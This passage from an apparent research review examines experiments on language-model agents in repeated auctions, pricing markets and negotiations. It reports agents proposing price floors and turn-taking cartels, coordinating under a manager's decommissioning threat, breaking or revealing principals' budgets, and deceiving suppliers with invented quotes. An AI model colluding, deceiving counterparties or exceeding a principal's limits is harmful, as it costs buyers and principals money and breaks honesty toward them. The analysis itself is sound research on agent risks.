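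After each round, the GPT-4 agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. Bids by Q-learners that used this information climbed to about 90% of value, but the GPT-4 agents with the low-bid hint bid well below that on average. This may be because a Q-learner's update rule recalculates what every bid would have earned, while a language model given the same number may not use it. The GPT-4 agents could also remember past rounds and use the information to retaliate.

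The contrast between the prompts shows that one sentence can determine whether agents bid competitively, but the reason is less clear. Suppose two agents tie at $7.70 for a $10 item. Each earns $1.15 per round on average, and either could earn $2.29 by bidding $7.71. An agent could work this out from the table of past rounds. If it still doesn't raise its bid, it may expect its rival to retaliate, in which case the low bids are tacit coordination. But it may also have taken the hint as advice to bid low, or not have done the arithmetic.

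The experiment's design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. No runs used the basic prompt without a hint, so one hint may have lowered bids or the other may have raised them. Each agent faced a rival with the same prompt, so the data do not show how an agent with the low-bid hint responds to a more competitive rival.

The prompt also gives each agent only its own value. A bidder that doesn't know its rival's value has good reason to bid below its own, and the textbook bid with two bidders is half its value. An agent that started at half and raised its bid slowly would have a low average bid without any coordination. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents with the high-bid hint didn't know their rivals' values either and still bid close to full value.

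### Wording changes bids in single auctions too

Wording can also change bids when bidders have no later rounds to retaliate in. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran one-shot second-price auctions with three language model bidders and values between $0 and $49. GPT-4o bid $3.30 below its value on average, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below. They then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price and asked each bidder only whether it would stay in. The gaps shrank to $0.50 and $0.30, although the rules for who wins and what the winner pays stayed the same.

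Changing only the text also reduced errors, by roughly half when the prompt laid out the possible outcomes of a bid. Prompts that asked models to consider their opponents' actions or beliefs made play worse overall across the auctions and a separate school-matching task. So a model that thinks about its rivals and then bids too low may be confused rather than collusive. More capable models already bid close to their values, so they had little error for these prompts to correct.

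The models' short written plans were a poor guide to how they bid. When prompts improved the bids, the plans did not show a matching improvement in strategic understanding, and another prompt changed the plans with no detectable effect on the bids. For the same reason, a bidder's notes would be unreliable evidence of whether it was colluding.

Prompt wording can also affect whether rivals' bids move together. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), language models bid for ads on behalf of competing brands, and rival agents saw the same conversation and the same signal of demand. When prompted to judge the conversation, the agents made bids with a correlation of 0.78. When they were prompted to calculate a bid, the correlation fell to 0.06 and the bids clustered near zero. The first set of bids moved together because the agents had common information, but a seller could suspect collusion in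 either case.

A prompt can also make agents more competitive than theory predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices in a simulated market below the one-shot equilibrium.

### Fear of price wars in the pricing experiments

Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments offer better evidence about why a language model might hold back from competing, although they concern sellers. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both main prompts, including one with a hint that undercutting the rival usually increases sales. Under the other prompt, which only repeated the importance of profit, profits were close to monopoly levels. The auction result is less robust than the pricing result, because a similar hint that higher bids win more often made bidding almost fully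 competitive.

The researchers also tested the two pricing prompts against each other. The agent with the undercutting prompt earned more, which gives a firm a reason to choose that prompt. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so its prices depended on its rival as well as its prompt.

The agents' plans sometimes mentioned price wars, mostly as something to avoid. Such sentences were rare (239 out of 88,419), and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the text affected prices. They rewound completed runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, on a scale where the product costs 1 to make. When the researchers inserted sentences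 about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, because the researchers erased them in both tests.

This is good evidence of cause and effect, but the effect is small, at about 9% of the gap between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The agents also reacted only mildly to each other's prices. Under the profit prompt, the paper's estimates imply that if one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other would cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and by only about 2 cents in total if the first seller kept its price down. Retaliation this weak would probably not deter a seller that could predict it, although a large price cut might provoke a stronger reaction than these averages suggest. The agents may therefore have overestimated the risk of a price war.

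Under the patience condition, agents that care less about the future should find it harder to coordinate. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding to the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed (1.685, versus 1.689 without the addition), and price wars were 1.7 times as likely to come up in the agents' plans. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model think about it more. The test does not refute the theory, because even a very patient agent can prefer to be paid sooner, but it suggests that experimenters can't set a language model's patience by adding a sentence to its prompt.

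In February 2026, the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Language models therefore still tended to price high after two years of progress. The auction results still come from the 2024 data.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. This market nearly mirrors a first-price auction between bidders with equal values. Agents that set a new price each round from the raw price history, as in Fish and colleagues' design, kept prices high even there. Other agents received a summary of past results and chose a set of price probabilities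 only once every 25 or 50 rounds. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices moved toward the competitive level.

An advertiser would probably use something closer to the slower design, because calling a large model for every ad auction would be expensive. If the pricing result carries over to bidding, Fish and colleagues' auction experiment may overstate the risk in fast ad markets. It would be more relevant to large, infrequent auctions, where a firm can afford to have the model consider each bid.

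### Holding out for a higher payout

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) makes the most direct claim of tacit collusion among language model bidders. In its experiment, a platform runs repeated Dutch auctions. The platform posts payouts, and the bidders decide when to accept. Because the bidders receive the money, coordinating means holding out for a higher payout at the platform's expense.

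Tolety derives a condition under which holding out is an equilibrium and a formula for the point at which it stops being one. A bidder faces the same basic trade-off as in a repeated first-price auction. Accepting early guarantees this round's payout, but rivals may respond by accepting even earlier in future rounds. The patience condition applies in the simplest version of such a game, so each added bidder makes holding out harder to sustain.

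In simulations with several language models, payouts exceeded the competitive level when there were few bidders and returned to it as the number of bidders grew. Some models coordinated by accepting at a focal point, a moment that stands out enough for each model to expect the others to choose it. Others played patiently, following the incentives in the theory. Tolety calls the results the first evidence of tacit collusion among language model bidders, but Fish and colleagues had collected their auction data 20 months earlier.

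The decline in payouts fits the theory, but it could also occur without coordination. Suppose a platform raises its offer from $0 to $10, and each bidder independently picks a random point in that range at which to accept. The bidder with the lowest point gets the job, so the average payout is $3.33 with two bidders, $1.67 with five and $0.91 with ten, even though no bidder has reacted to the number of rivals. A better test would measure the point at which each bidder plans to accept. That point should fall once there are too many bidders to sustain a high payout if they are coordinating, but stay the same if they are acting from habit.

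### Repeated auctions without bid suppression

Shah and colleagues tested for drift by having GPT-4o bid in 15 rounds of first-price and second-price auctions, with a prompt that listed every bid from earlier rounds. In the first-price auctions, the average error was 25.2% of the expected equilibrium bid in both the first five and the last five rounds. In the second-price auctions, the error rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

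This is evidence against rapid drift, but slower changes remain possible. Fish and colleagues' auctions lasted 20 times as long. Shah and colleagues also measured only the size of the errors, so a bidder that moved from 25% too high to 25% too low would seem unchanged. Each bidder's value changed every round, and the prompt included a reminder of this. Changing values may make coordination harder for language models, as they probably do for Q-learners.

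Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, found a clear price drift in the sellers' favour. Ten households with spare solar power and ten that needed power traded in a double auction for 100 rounds. GPT-5-mini bid for all of them, with instructions to maximize each household's surplus over future rounds. A household that failed to trade could buy from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour or sell to it at 10 cents. The auction price rose steadily from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end, which cut buyers' saving on the utility's price from about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2.

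Lotfi and colleagues compare this with an equilibrium price of 15 cents. But the buyers wanted exactly as much power as the sellers offered, so every price between 10 and 20 cents would clear the market. Any such price is also an equilibrium of a single round if everyone bids it, because a buyer that bid less or a seller that asked more would lose its trade. A price of 18 cents was bad for the buyers, but it doesn't prove that the sellers colluded.

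The paper attributes the rise to the buyers' weak alternative, since a buyer that refuses a high price has to pay the utility even more. But the sellers' alternative was also weak, because a seller that refused a low price would get only 10 cents from the utility. The same model apparently bargained harder as a seller than as a buyer, perhaps because of something it learned in training. A simple learning algorithm in the same market also ended above 15 cents, at about 16.5, so part of the rise may have come from the market's design. Holding down bids is the failure that would harm a seller in an ordinary auction, and the buyers' agents did not do it.

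### No direct test with budgets or return targets

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have had current language models with budgets or RoS constraints bid against each other in repeated auctions and measured whether their bids fell. *LBM* (2026) tests a language model autobidder with budgets and cost targets on an Alibaba ad-auction benchmark, but scores it on sales, spending and cost. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had twenty models bid in first-price auctions and found that bids from copies of the same model were slightly correlated, but studied that correlation rather than drift.

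These experiments leave out the case closest to online advertising, in which a bidder maximizes value within a budget. Fish and colleagues' agents gained directly from a lower price, while a value maximizer gains only if it can spend the savings elsewhere. A language model told to get as many clicks as possible within its budget should therefore have less reason to bid low when it can afford every click on offer. When its budget is tight, a lower price per click lets it buy more, and two such agents could both gain from competing less. An experiment could test this by varying only the budget. If a model bid low even when it had money to spare, its principal would lose clicks and gain nothing in return.

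### Telling coordination from wording and shading

The prompt's wording is the best-supported cause of the low bids in Fish and colleagues' auction, because it is the only thing the researchers changed between the two groups of runs. Coordination is also plausible, since similar agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. The low-bid hint may have led the agents to bid low, and the risk of retaliation may then have kept their bids low. Shading, a habit of bidding below value whatever the rival does, can't explain the results by itself, because the same model bid close to full value with the other hint.

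The hint may also have changed the agents' goal. An agent reminded that low payments mean high profits might try to get the best return per dollar instead of the most profit. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* showed that this goal lowers bids in first-price auctions without coordination.

Three changes to the auction would help separate the explanations:

| Change | If the agents coordinate | If they follow the hint | If they shade by habit |
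|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hint | Bids stay low | Bids rise | Bids stay low |
| Hold only one round | Bids rise to full value | Bids stay low | Bids stay low |
| Use a rival that always bids $7.70 for a $10 item | The agent learns to bid $7.71 | The agent bids as before | The agent bids as before |

The prompt would also have to state that both bidders value the item equally, because otherwise bidding below value would be reasonable even in a single round. The researchers could compare the fixed rival with one that bids $10 for several rounds whenever the agent outbids it. An agent that wins every item against the fixed rival but holds back against the one that retaliates is responding to the threat. The researchers could then replace the agent's plans with a warning about bidding wars, as Fish and colleagues did for price wars, to show whether its written reasoning affects its bids.

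Newer models would make the results easier to interpret. In Shah and colleagues' one-round auctions with private values, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at the equilibrium. If a model this accurate were to bid low in a repeated auction without a hint, habit and poor arithmetic would be unlikely to explain it. The tests could also be cheap, since Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions, mostly with GPT-4o, for less than $400.

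## Experiments with language model traders that can communicate

When agents can message each other, researchers can read what they propose instead of inferring coordination from prices alone. Language models with a chat channel have often used it to propose fixing prices. It is less clear that these proposals moved prices much or earned the agents any money.

### More coordination, less profit

Agrawal and colleagues tested how messages between sellers affected their double auction, in which five buyers valued a lot at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. GPT-4.1 played all ten traders. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, which they read before setting their next asks. In ten other sessions, the sellers could not communicate. The prompt told sellers to seek the highest profit and did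 not suggest a use for the messages. Further sessions allowed messages and added a threat from the seller's chief executive, a warning of oversight, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |
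| Messages and threat | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $377.81 (200.40 to 592.63) |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $364.69 (258.27 to 481.24) |
| Messages, threat and oversight | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $449.89 (325.88 to 578.95) |

Sellers that could talk showed more signs of coordination in their private reasoning, which another language model scored from 1 to 4. Their asks stayed above the competitive price of $90 and became more alike over the session. Sellers that could not talk stopped asking more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

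Yet the sellers that talked earned less on average, because they sold less. If every possible trade had happened at $90, the five sellers would have earned $1,500 in total. Dividing total profit by the profit on an average trade suggests that the sellers sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots when they talked and about 80 when they didn't. A high ask is profitable only if a buyer accepts it, and these buyers could also hold out for a better price.

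Neither difference is well established. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that a price gap this large would occur about 6% of the time if messages had no effect, and a profit gap this large about 25% of the time. Sellers with messages also turned more of their high asks into profit toward the end, so a longer session might have reversed the ranking.

The $90 benchmark is also imprecise, because any price from $80 to $100 can clear the market and be an equilibrium. Lotfi and colleagues' energy market also had a wide range of equilibrium prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which puts language models into a classic type of double-auction experiment, notes that they may settle above the competitive price without colluding. It therefore warns against treating high prices like those in Agrawal and colleagues' market as evidence of collusion. Comparing sessions with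 and without messages is safer, since the same model traded in both.

Mixing models did not clearly help buyers. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at $89.37 on average, between the all-GPT price of $91.44 and the all-Claude price of $88.63. The mixed group had the highest average profit of the three groups, although the intervals overlap.

### A manager's threat and announced oversight

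The chief executive's message told each seller that management was tracking the average price of its completed trades and would decommission it unless it kept healthy margins. This raised the trade price by almost $6, far more than messages alone did, but the sellers completed only about 23 trades.

The threat gave sellers a reason to protect their average price even at the expense of their company's profit. A seller that refuses a trade at $92, for example, costs its company $12. Each seller could therefore have held out without considering its rivals, a possibility that Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. But some sellers also coordinated. In the tenth round of one session, with no trades yet, a seller urged the others to "remain disciplined above $96.57". The manager's message had not mentioned rivals, so a firm could push its agents toward a cartel without meaning to.

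In the oversight sessions, the prompt warned that the exchange was monitoring messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it caught colluding. The trade price was about $4 lower than with unmonitored messages, and about the same as in the sessions without messages. The warning may not explain the whole drop, because the software also shortened the sellers' messages once a monitoring model gave them its highest collusion score. When the researchers combined oversight with the threat used in other sessions, the price was almost the same as with that threat alone.

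### Price floors and turn-taking

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post by the user lechmazur, tested more models in a smaller market. Three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed bids and asks for eight rounds, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. The traders had private values and could message anyone through a chat channel. Their instructions were to maximize profit over the session, with no mention of coordination. OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and rated the "illegality" of each agent's conduct out of 10.

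| Developer | Share of games scored 7 or higher, by model |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 57% (Qwen-3 235B) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4), 32% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| DeepSeek | 71% (R1), 26% (V3) |
| Google | 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Mistral | 47% (Medium 3) |
| OpenAI | 62% (o4-mini), 51% (o3), 23% (GPT-4o) |
| xAI | 75% (Grok 4), 30% (Grok 3 Mini Beta), 19% (Grok 3 Beta) |

Many of the messages proposed price floors, under which all sellers would ask at least a stated amount and promise not to undercut each other. Others proposed taking turns submitting the lower ask, which wins the trade, so that a seller would give up a sale now in return for one later. GPT-4o wrote to another seller, "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win." They would swap in the next round.

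The scores did not measure how much buyers stood to lose. DeepSeek R1 received a 10 in a game where one of its proposed floors was $66 and its cost was $65. Claude Opus 4 received a 9 in a game where it proposed asking at least $70 when its cost was $6.

### Talk as evidence of collusion

Both studies use language models as judges. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 500 rounds ten times each, and the repeated scores agreed almost perfectly. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its scores could still be wrong. A seller that has just read its rivals' messages will probably mention them in its reasoning, which may raise its coordination score regardless of the price it then asks.

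The illegality scores are harder to interpret. When lechmazur blocked messages between traders on the same side, some sellers arranged trades with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed to ask $40 while a buyer bid $64, which gave a price of $52, and o3 scored this 9 out of 10. Agreeing on a price with a customer is ordinary bargaining in most markets. In a sealed auction it may shut out rival traders, but it is not the same as rivals fixing a price. Some games appear in the results for more than one model, so a model's score may partly reflect the behavior of the other models in its games.

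Agents that agree to collude do not always follow through. In *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of language models working on shared tasks, agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose actions that did not, a pattern the paper calls "collusion on paper". In a simulated vending-machine contest run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost the models $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The illegality scores from lechmazur show how readily models proposed collusion but not what it cost buyers, because lechmazur does not compare prices with and without chat.

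Even when all the sellers have agreed on a high price, that price may not depend on enforcement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that a cartel is enforced only if rivals respond to undercutting with price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. Neither chat experiment tested this by forcing a seller to undercut and measuring the rivals' response.

The prompts may also have encouraged collusion. Lechmazur's prompt told each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that a separate system handled risk checks. This could have led a model to treat compliance with competition law as outside its role, when it might otherwise have taken the law into account. Firms may well divide work this way, but the results may not apply to an agent with broader responsibilities.

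Giving agents a chat channel may itself suggest collusion to them. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to interpret the channel as "an implicit nudge towards collusive behavior", and their sellers had little else to discuss. A fairer test would be to give agents a channel they need for legitimate business, such as arranging deliveries, and see whether they also use it to fix prices.

In trial runs, Agrawal and colleagues found that 20 rounds were sometimes too few for bids and asks to meet, so Lechmazur's eight rounds may show more about how sellers open negotiations than about whether their agreements last. Agrawal and colleagues' prompt also announced the last round, which in theory should make collusion break down. But research cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that people who can talk to each other keep colluding even then, and language models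 may well do the same.

### Tests on 2026 models

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small rerun of Agrawal and colleagues' market with GPT-6-Luna, using both seller messages and the chief executive's threat. In each of five sessions, all five sellers asked the same price in every round. After 20 rounds, the researchers continued each session for another ten in four different ways: they kept the threat, removed it silently, announced its withdrawal, or removed it and erased the sellers' memories and chat. The price did not change in any of these continuations. Sellers whose memories had been erased read the public record of trades and matched the last price.

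This is much tighter alignment than GPT-4.1 showed, but the rerun had no sessions that began without messages or the threat, so it cannot separate their effects from the model's own tendencies. The high price can also last without a cartel, because once buyers are paying $96, a seller that copies the last price sells its lot and has no reason to ask for less. Cutting off communication may therefore do little good after a high price has formed.

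High prices from this model can also be a mistake. In a separate pricing test without chat, two of five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers stayed above the monopoly price, so both sellers in each pair would have earned more by charging less.

Andon Labs' simulations test price-setting rather than bidding, and sellers can use messages for purposes other than collusion, such as emailing suppliers. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination, so the higher volume does not fully explain the difference.

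Later models differ sharply in how readily they collude. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. However, these three models played only four games, all against each other, so they did not face a rival that readily formed cartels, as Opus 5 did. All three also deceived suppliers, for example by inventing competing quotes, so a model that refuses to collude may still misreport to the other side of a deal.

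### From sellers to bidders

These experiments mostly concern sellers that want high prices, while a bidder buying for a principal wants low ones. The findings apply more directly to reverse auctions, where the bidders are sellers. Results for buyers may not mirror those for sellers, since GPT-5-mini bargained harder as a seller than as a buyer in Lotfi and colleagues' market. Agrawal and colleagues' software has a setting that lets buyers message each other, but they report no sessions that used it.

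Colluding bidders also face more temptation to cheat in a first-price auction for a single item. Once Agrawal and colleagues' buyers accept a price, all five sellers can sell at that price, and none gains by undercutting. But in a single-item auction, a bidder can take the whole profit by bidding a cent more than agreed. The turn-taking messages in lechmazur's experiment are therefore especially relevant, because the agents use them to settle who wins.

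On the other hand, bidders might gain more from a successful agreement than these sellers did. Sellers that asked too much lost trades because buyers could wait. If two bidders agree to offer $2 for a $10 ad slot and the auction has no minimum price, one of them still gets the slot for $2. A minimum price would let the seller refuse that offer, as the buyers here refused high prices.

Rival advertising autobidders usually have no shared chat channel, and their auctions run too fast for them to exchange messages before each bid. But an agency running agents for several clients could easily create such a channel.

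An advertiser could create pressure similar to the chief executive's threat by telling its bidding agent that it will be judged on the average price it pays per click. The agent can improve that average by refusing expensive clicks, even when they are worth buying. Two rival agents with this instruction might both bid low without coordinating. To find out whether messages lowered bids further, a researcher would need to compare agents that can communicate with agents that have the same instruction but cannot.

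## Experiments on whether language model agents keep to budgets and values

An agent can cost its principal money without colluding. It may spend more than the principal allowed, tell the seller how much the principal can afford, bid the wrong amount given the value in its prompt, or misreport what it did. Most experiments on budgets use negotiations between one buyer and one seller, where the budget is the highest price the buyer may accept.

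### Breaking the budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 products, which were electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller was given the wholesale cost, and the buyer was given the retail price and its own budget. The buyer's prompt told it to "only accept the deal if it's within budget".

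The researchers gave the buyer one of five budgets. For a product with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $800, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $900, $800 and $640. At $640, the negotiation should end without a deal, because the seller would lose money at any price the buyer could afford.

| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below its cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
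| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, so the table understates the risk for a principal with little to spend. If each budget level counts equally, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about one in five negotiations with a budget below that price.

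Weak models broke their budgets most often, but bargaining skill doesn't fully explain how often models overspent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were among the best negotiators in the experiment, yet they overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini. The lower overspending rates are uncertain because GPT-4o judged from each conversation whether the buyer had accepted and at what price. A few errors per hundred conversations could produce rates of 1% to 3%.

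Newer models did better in a test that doesn't depend on such readings. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a model states each offer in a fixed format and bargains with a simulated counterpart that follows known formulas. The model must not go above a maximum price when it buys or below a minimum when it sells. In a third of the negotiations, no price satisfies both sides. A critical violation is an offer or acceptance beyond the model's own limit, a price outside the permitted range, or an invalid action.

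Each of 13 models negotiated 1,800 times. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini committed no critical violations. Gemma-4-31B and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro each committed critical violations in one negotiation. The other four did so in 0.61% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), 1.33% (GLM-5.1), 1.50% (Grok 4.20) and 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) of their negotiations.

Few of these violations led to a bad deal. In the negotiations where no deal should have been possible, only Qwen3.6-Plus reached one, at a rate of 0.17%, which works out to one case in 600. GLM-5.1 sometimes went past its own limit in these negotiations, but the counterpart refused. A counterpart with a less restrictive limit might have accepted.

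A model can also keep to its limits by making fewer deals. GPT-4o-mini had no violations in TERMS-Bench, but it closed only 52% of the possible deals, while GLM-5.1 captured more of the available gain than any model except Claude Opus 4.6. Even when a model has no violations in 1,800 negotiations, its true violation rate could be as high as about 1 in 600, which would matter for an agent that makes thousands of purchases a day.

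Agents fail more often when they have to work out the limit themselves. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The prompts contained the profit formulas, but the agents had to apply them to each offer. The cheapest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the flagship models in 0.0%.

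None of these tests requires the agent to keep a running total. A buyer with a budget of $1,000 only has to notice that a price of $1,100 exceeds it. An advertiser's daily budget covers thousands of small purchases, so the agent has to subtract each payment from what is left. A model that refuses every $1,100 offer could still overspend a $1,000 budget by making a hundred purchases of $11.

### Revealing the budget

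The prompt in *The Automated but Risky Game* also told buyers not to reveal their budget "unless necessary". Many revealed it anyway when a seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then based its offers on that budget, even if it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. For example, a buyer with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 product might agree to pay $1,150.

The researchers call a deal above the retail price an overpayment. Overpayment was most common at the highest budget level, where a buyer can pay more than the retail price and still stay within budget. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models all overpaid to some degree. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models did not. GPT-4o-mini had the best record on budgets, but by overpaying it still failed some of its principals, who had instructed it to get the lowest possible price.

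Disclosing the budget does not fully explain the overpayment, because the buyer's prompt included the retail price and the buyer could have refused to pay more. The explanation of how buyers overpaid also comes from reading a sample of conversations. To measure how much more buyers pay because of disclosure, a researcher would need to compare the same buyers with and without the budget in their prompts, and have separate software reject any deal above the budget.

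A large budget seems to weaken a buyer agent's bargaining, apart from any effect of disclosing the budget to the seller. Buyers with more money tended to accept the first offer within budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Part of this gap arises because low budgets require discounts. A buyer that keeps to an $800 budget, for example, can accept a $1,000 product only at a discount of at least 20%. But an agent whose principal tells it to spend "up to" some amount may also treat that amount as a fair price.

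Conversation also hurt agents in TERMS-Bench, where some simulated counterparts sent messages that gave honest hints about how tough they were. All 13 models captured 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less of the available gain when they received these hints, which should have helped them negotiate. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

A seller in a sealed-bid auction cannot ask bidders questions, so this weakness matters mainly where agents negotiate purchases or can exchange messages before they bid.

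### Bidding the wrong amount for the stated value

Auctions make it easy to check whether an agent acts on the value in its prompt, because auction theory gives the right bid for that value. Zhu, Shah and Parkes recorded GPT-4o's bids against two rivals under three payment rules. The highest bidder won and paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, depending on the rule. Under the third-price rule, which is used in laboratory experiments, the winner usually pays far less than it bids. The equilibrium bid with three bidders is therefore twice the bidder's value, according to the formula that Shah and colleagues use.

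| Average bid as a share of value | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with three bidders | 67% | 100% | 200% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 107% | 107% |

The correct bid triples from the first column to the last, but GPT-4o's bid barely changes. The GPT-4o figures come from at least about 3,600 bids under each rule, while those for the other models come from between 150 and 330.

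GPT-4o's written plans show that it chose the wrong strategy and then followed it. It stated an intention to bid below value in 66% of its first-price plans, 68% of its second-price plans and 60% of its third-price plans. In one second-price auction for an item worth $34, it planned to bid "just below my value" to increase its profit, and bid $33.90. Bidding below value makes sense in a first-price auction, but it doesn't increase profit in a second-price auction because the winner pays the second-highest bid. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across the four models. The reasoning in the plans, however, is an unreliable guide to why bids change.

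People also find some payment rules harder than others, and Shah and colleagues compared their errors with those of language models. They measured the average error as a percentage of the expected equilibrium bid, and reconstructed the human figures from published experiments. People's error was 25% in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price auctions, compared with 28% and 9% for GPT-4o, 24% and 10% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 27% and 3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three models, like people, made larger errors in first-price auctions, even where their errors ran in the opposite direction from people's.

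GPT-5-mini's error was below 0.3% in both formats, but it produced no usable bids in auctions with a rising price. In these auctions the bidder has to say at every step whether it will stay in, and the model stated the best strategy instead of completing the steps.

GPT-5-mini was also less accurate when it had to estimate the item's value. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. In these auctions, GPT-5-mini's error was 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o.

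*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions against simulated human bidders. Both models bid too aggressively when their estimates were high and suffered the winner's curse, though feedback on past outcomes made it less severe. An advertiser whose agent must estimate what a click is worth faces a similar risk of overbidding.

Small reasoning models can also bid too high when they aren't asked to estimate anything. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the value of an item and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. For example, if the item is worth $100 and bids of $50, $70 and $90 have chances of 60%, 80% and 95%, the expected profits are $30, $24 and $9.50, so $50 is the best of the three.

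When the models made mistakes, they tended to pick the highest bid on the menu. In tests with win chances based on eBay closing prices and reasoning cut off after 768 tokens, these mistakes reduced profit by 7% to 17% compared with calculating the best bid. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause. Often the model had written down the best bid's profit and ranked it first among those it had computed, but then chose another bid.

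Much of this loss came from how the researchers ran the models. In one case, Qwen3-4B had correctly ranked the best bid first, but it ran out of tokens while working on another option and answered with the highest bid. Without the cutoff, it finished and chose correctly. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models closed 91% to 100% of the gap between answering without reasoning and using a calculator. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, still limited to 768 tokens, went from closing 42% of that gap to closing 84% when the software marked its reasoning as finished before asking for the answer. A company could therefore blame its agent for overbidding that was caused by a setting chosen to save money.

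### When a shared mistake looks like collusion

Suppose three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $6 and compete in a second-price auction. If their agents bid truthfully, the first advertiser wins and pays $8. If all three agents bid 88% of value, as GPT-4o does on average, the bids are $8.80, $7.04 and $5.28. The same advertiser wins but pays $7.04, so the seller earns 12% less.

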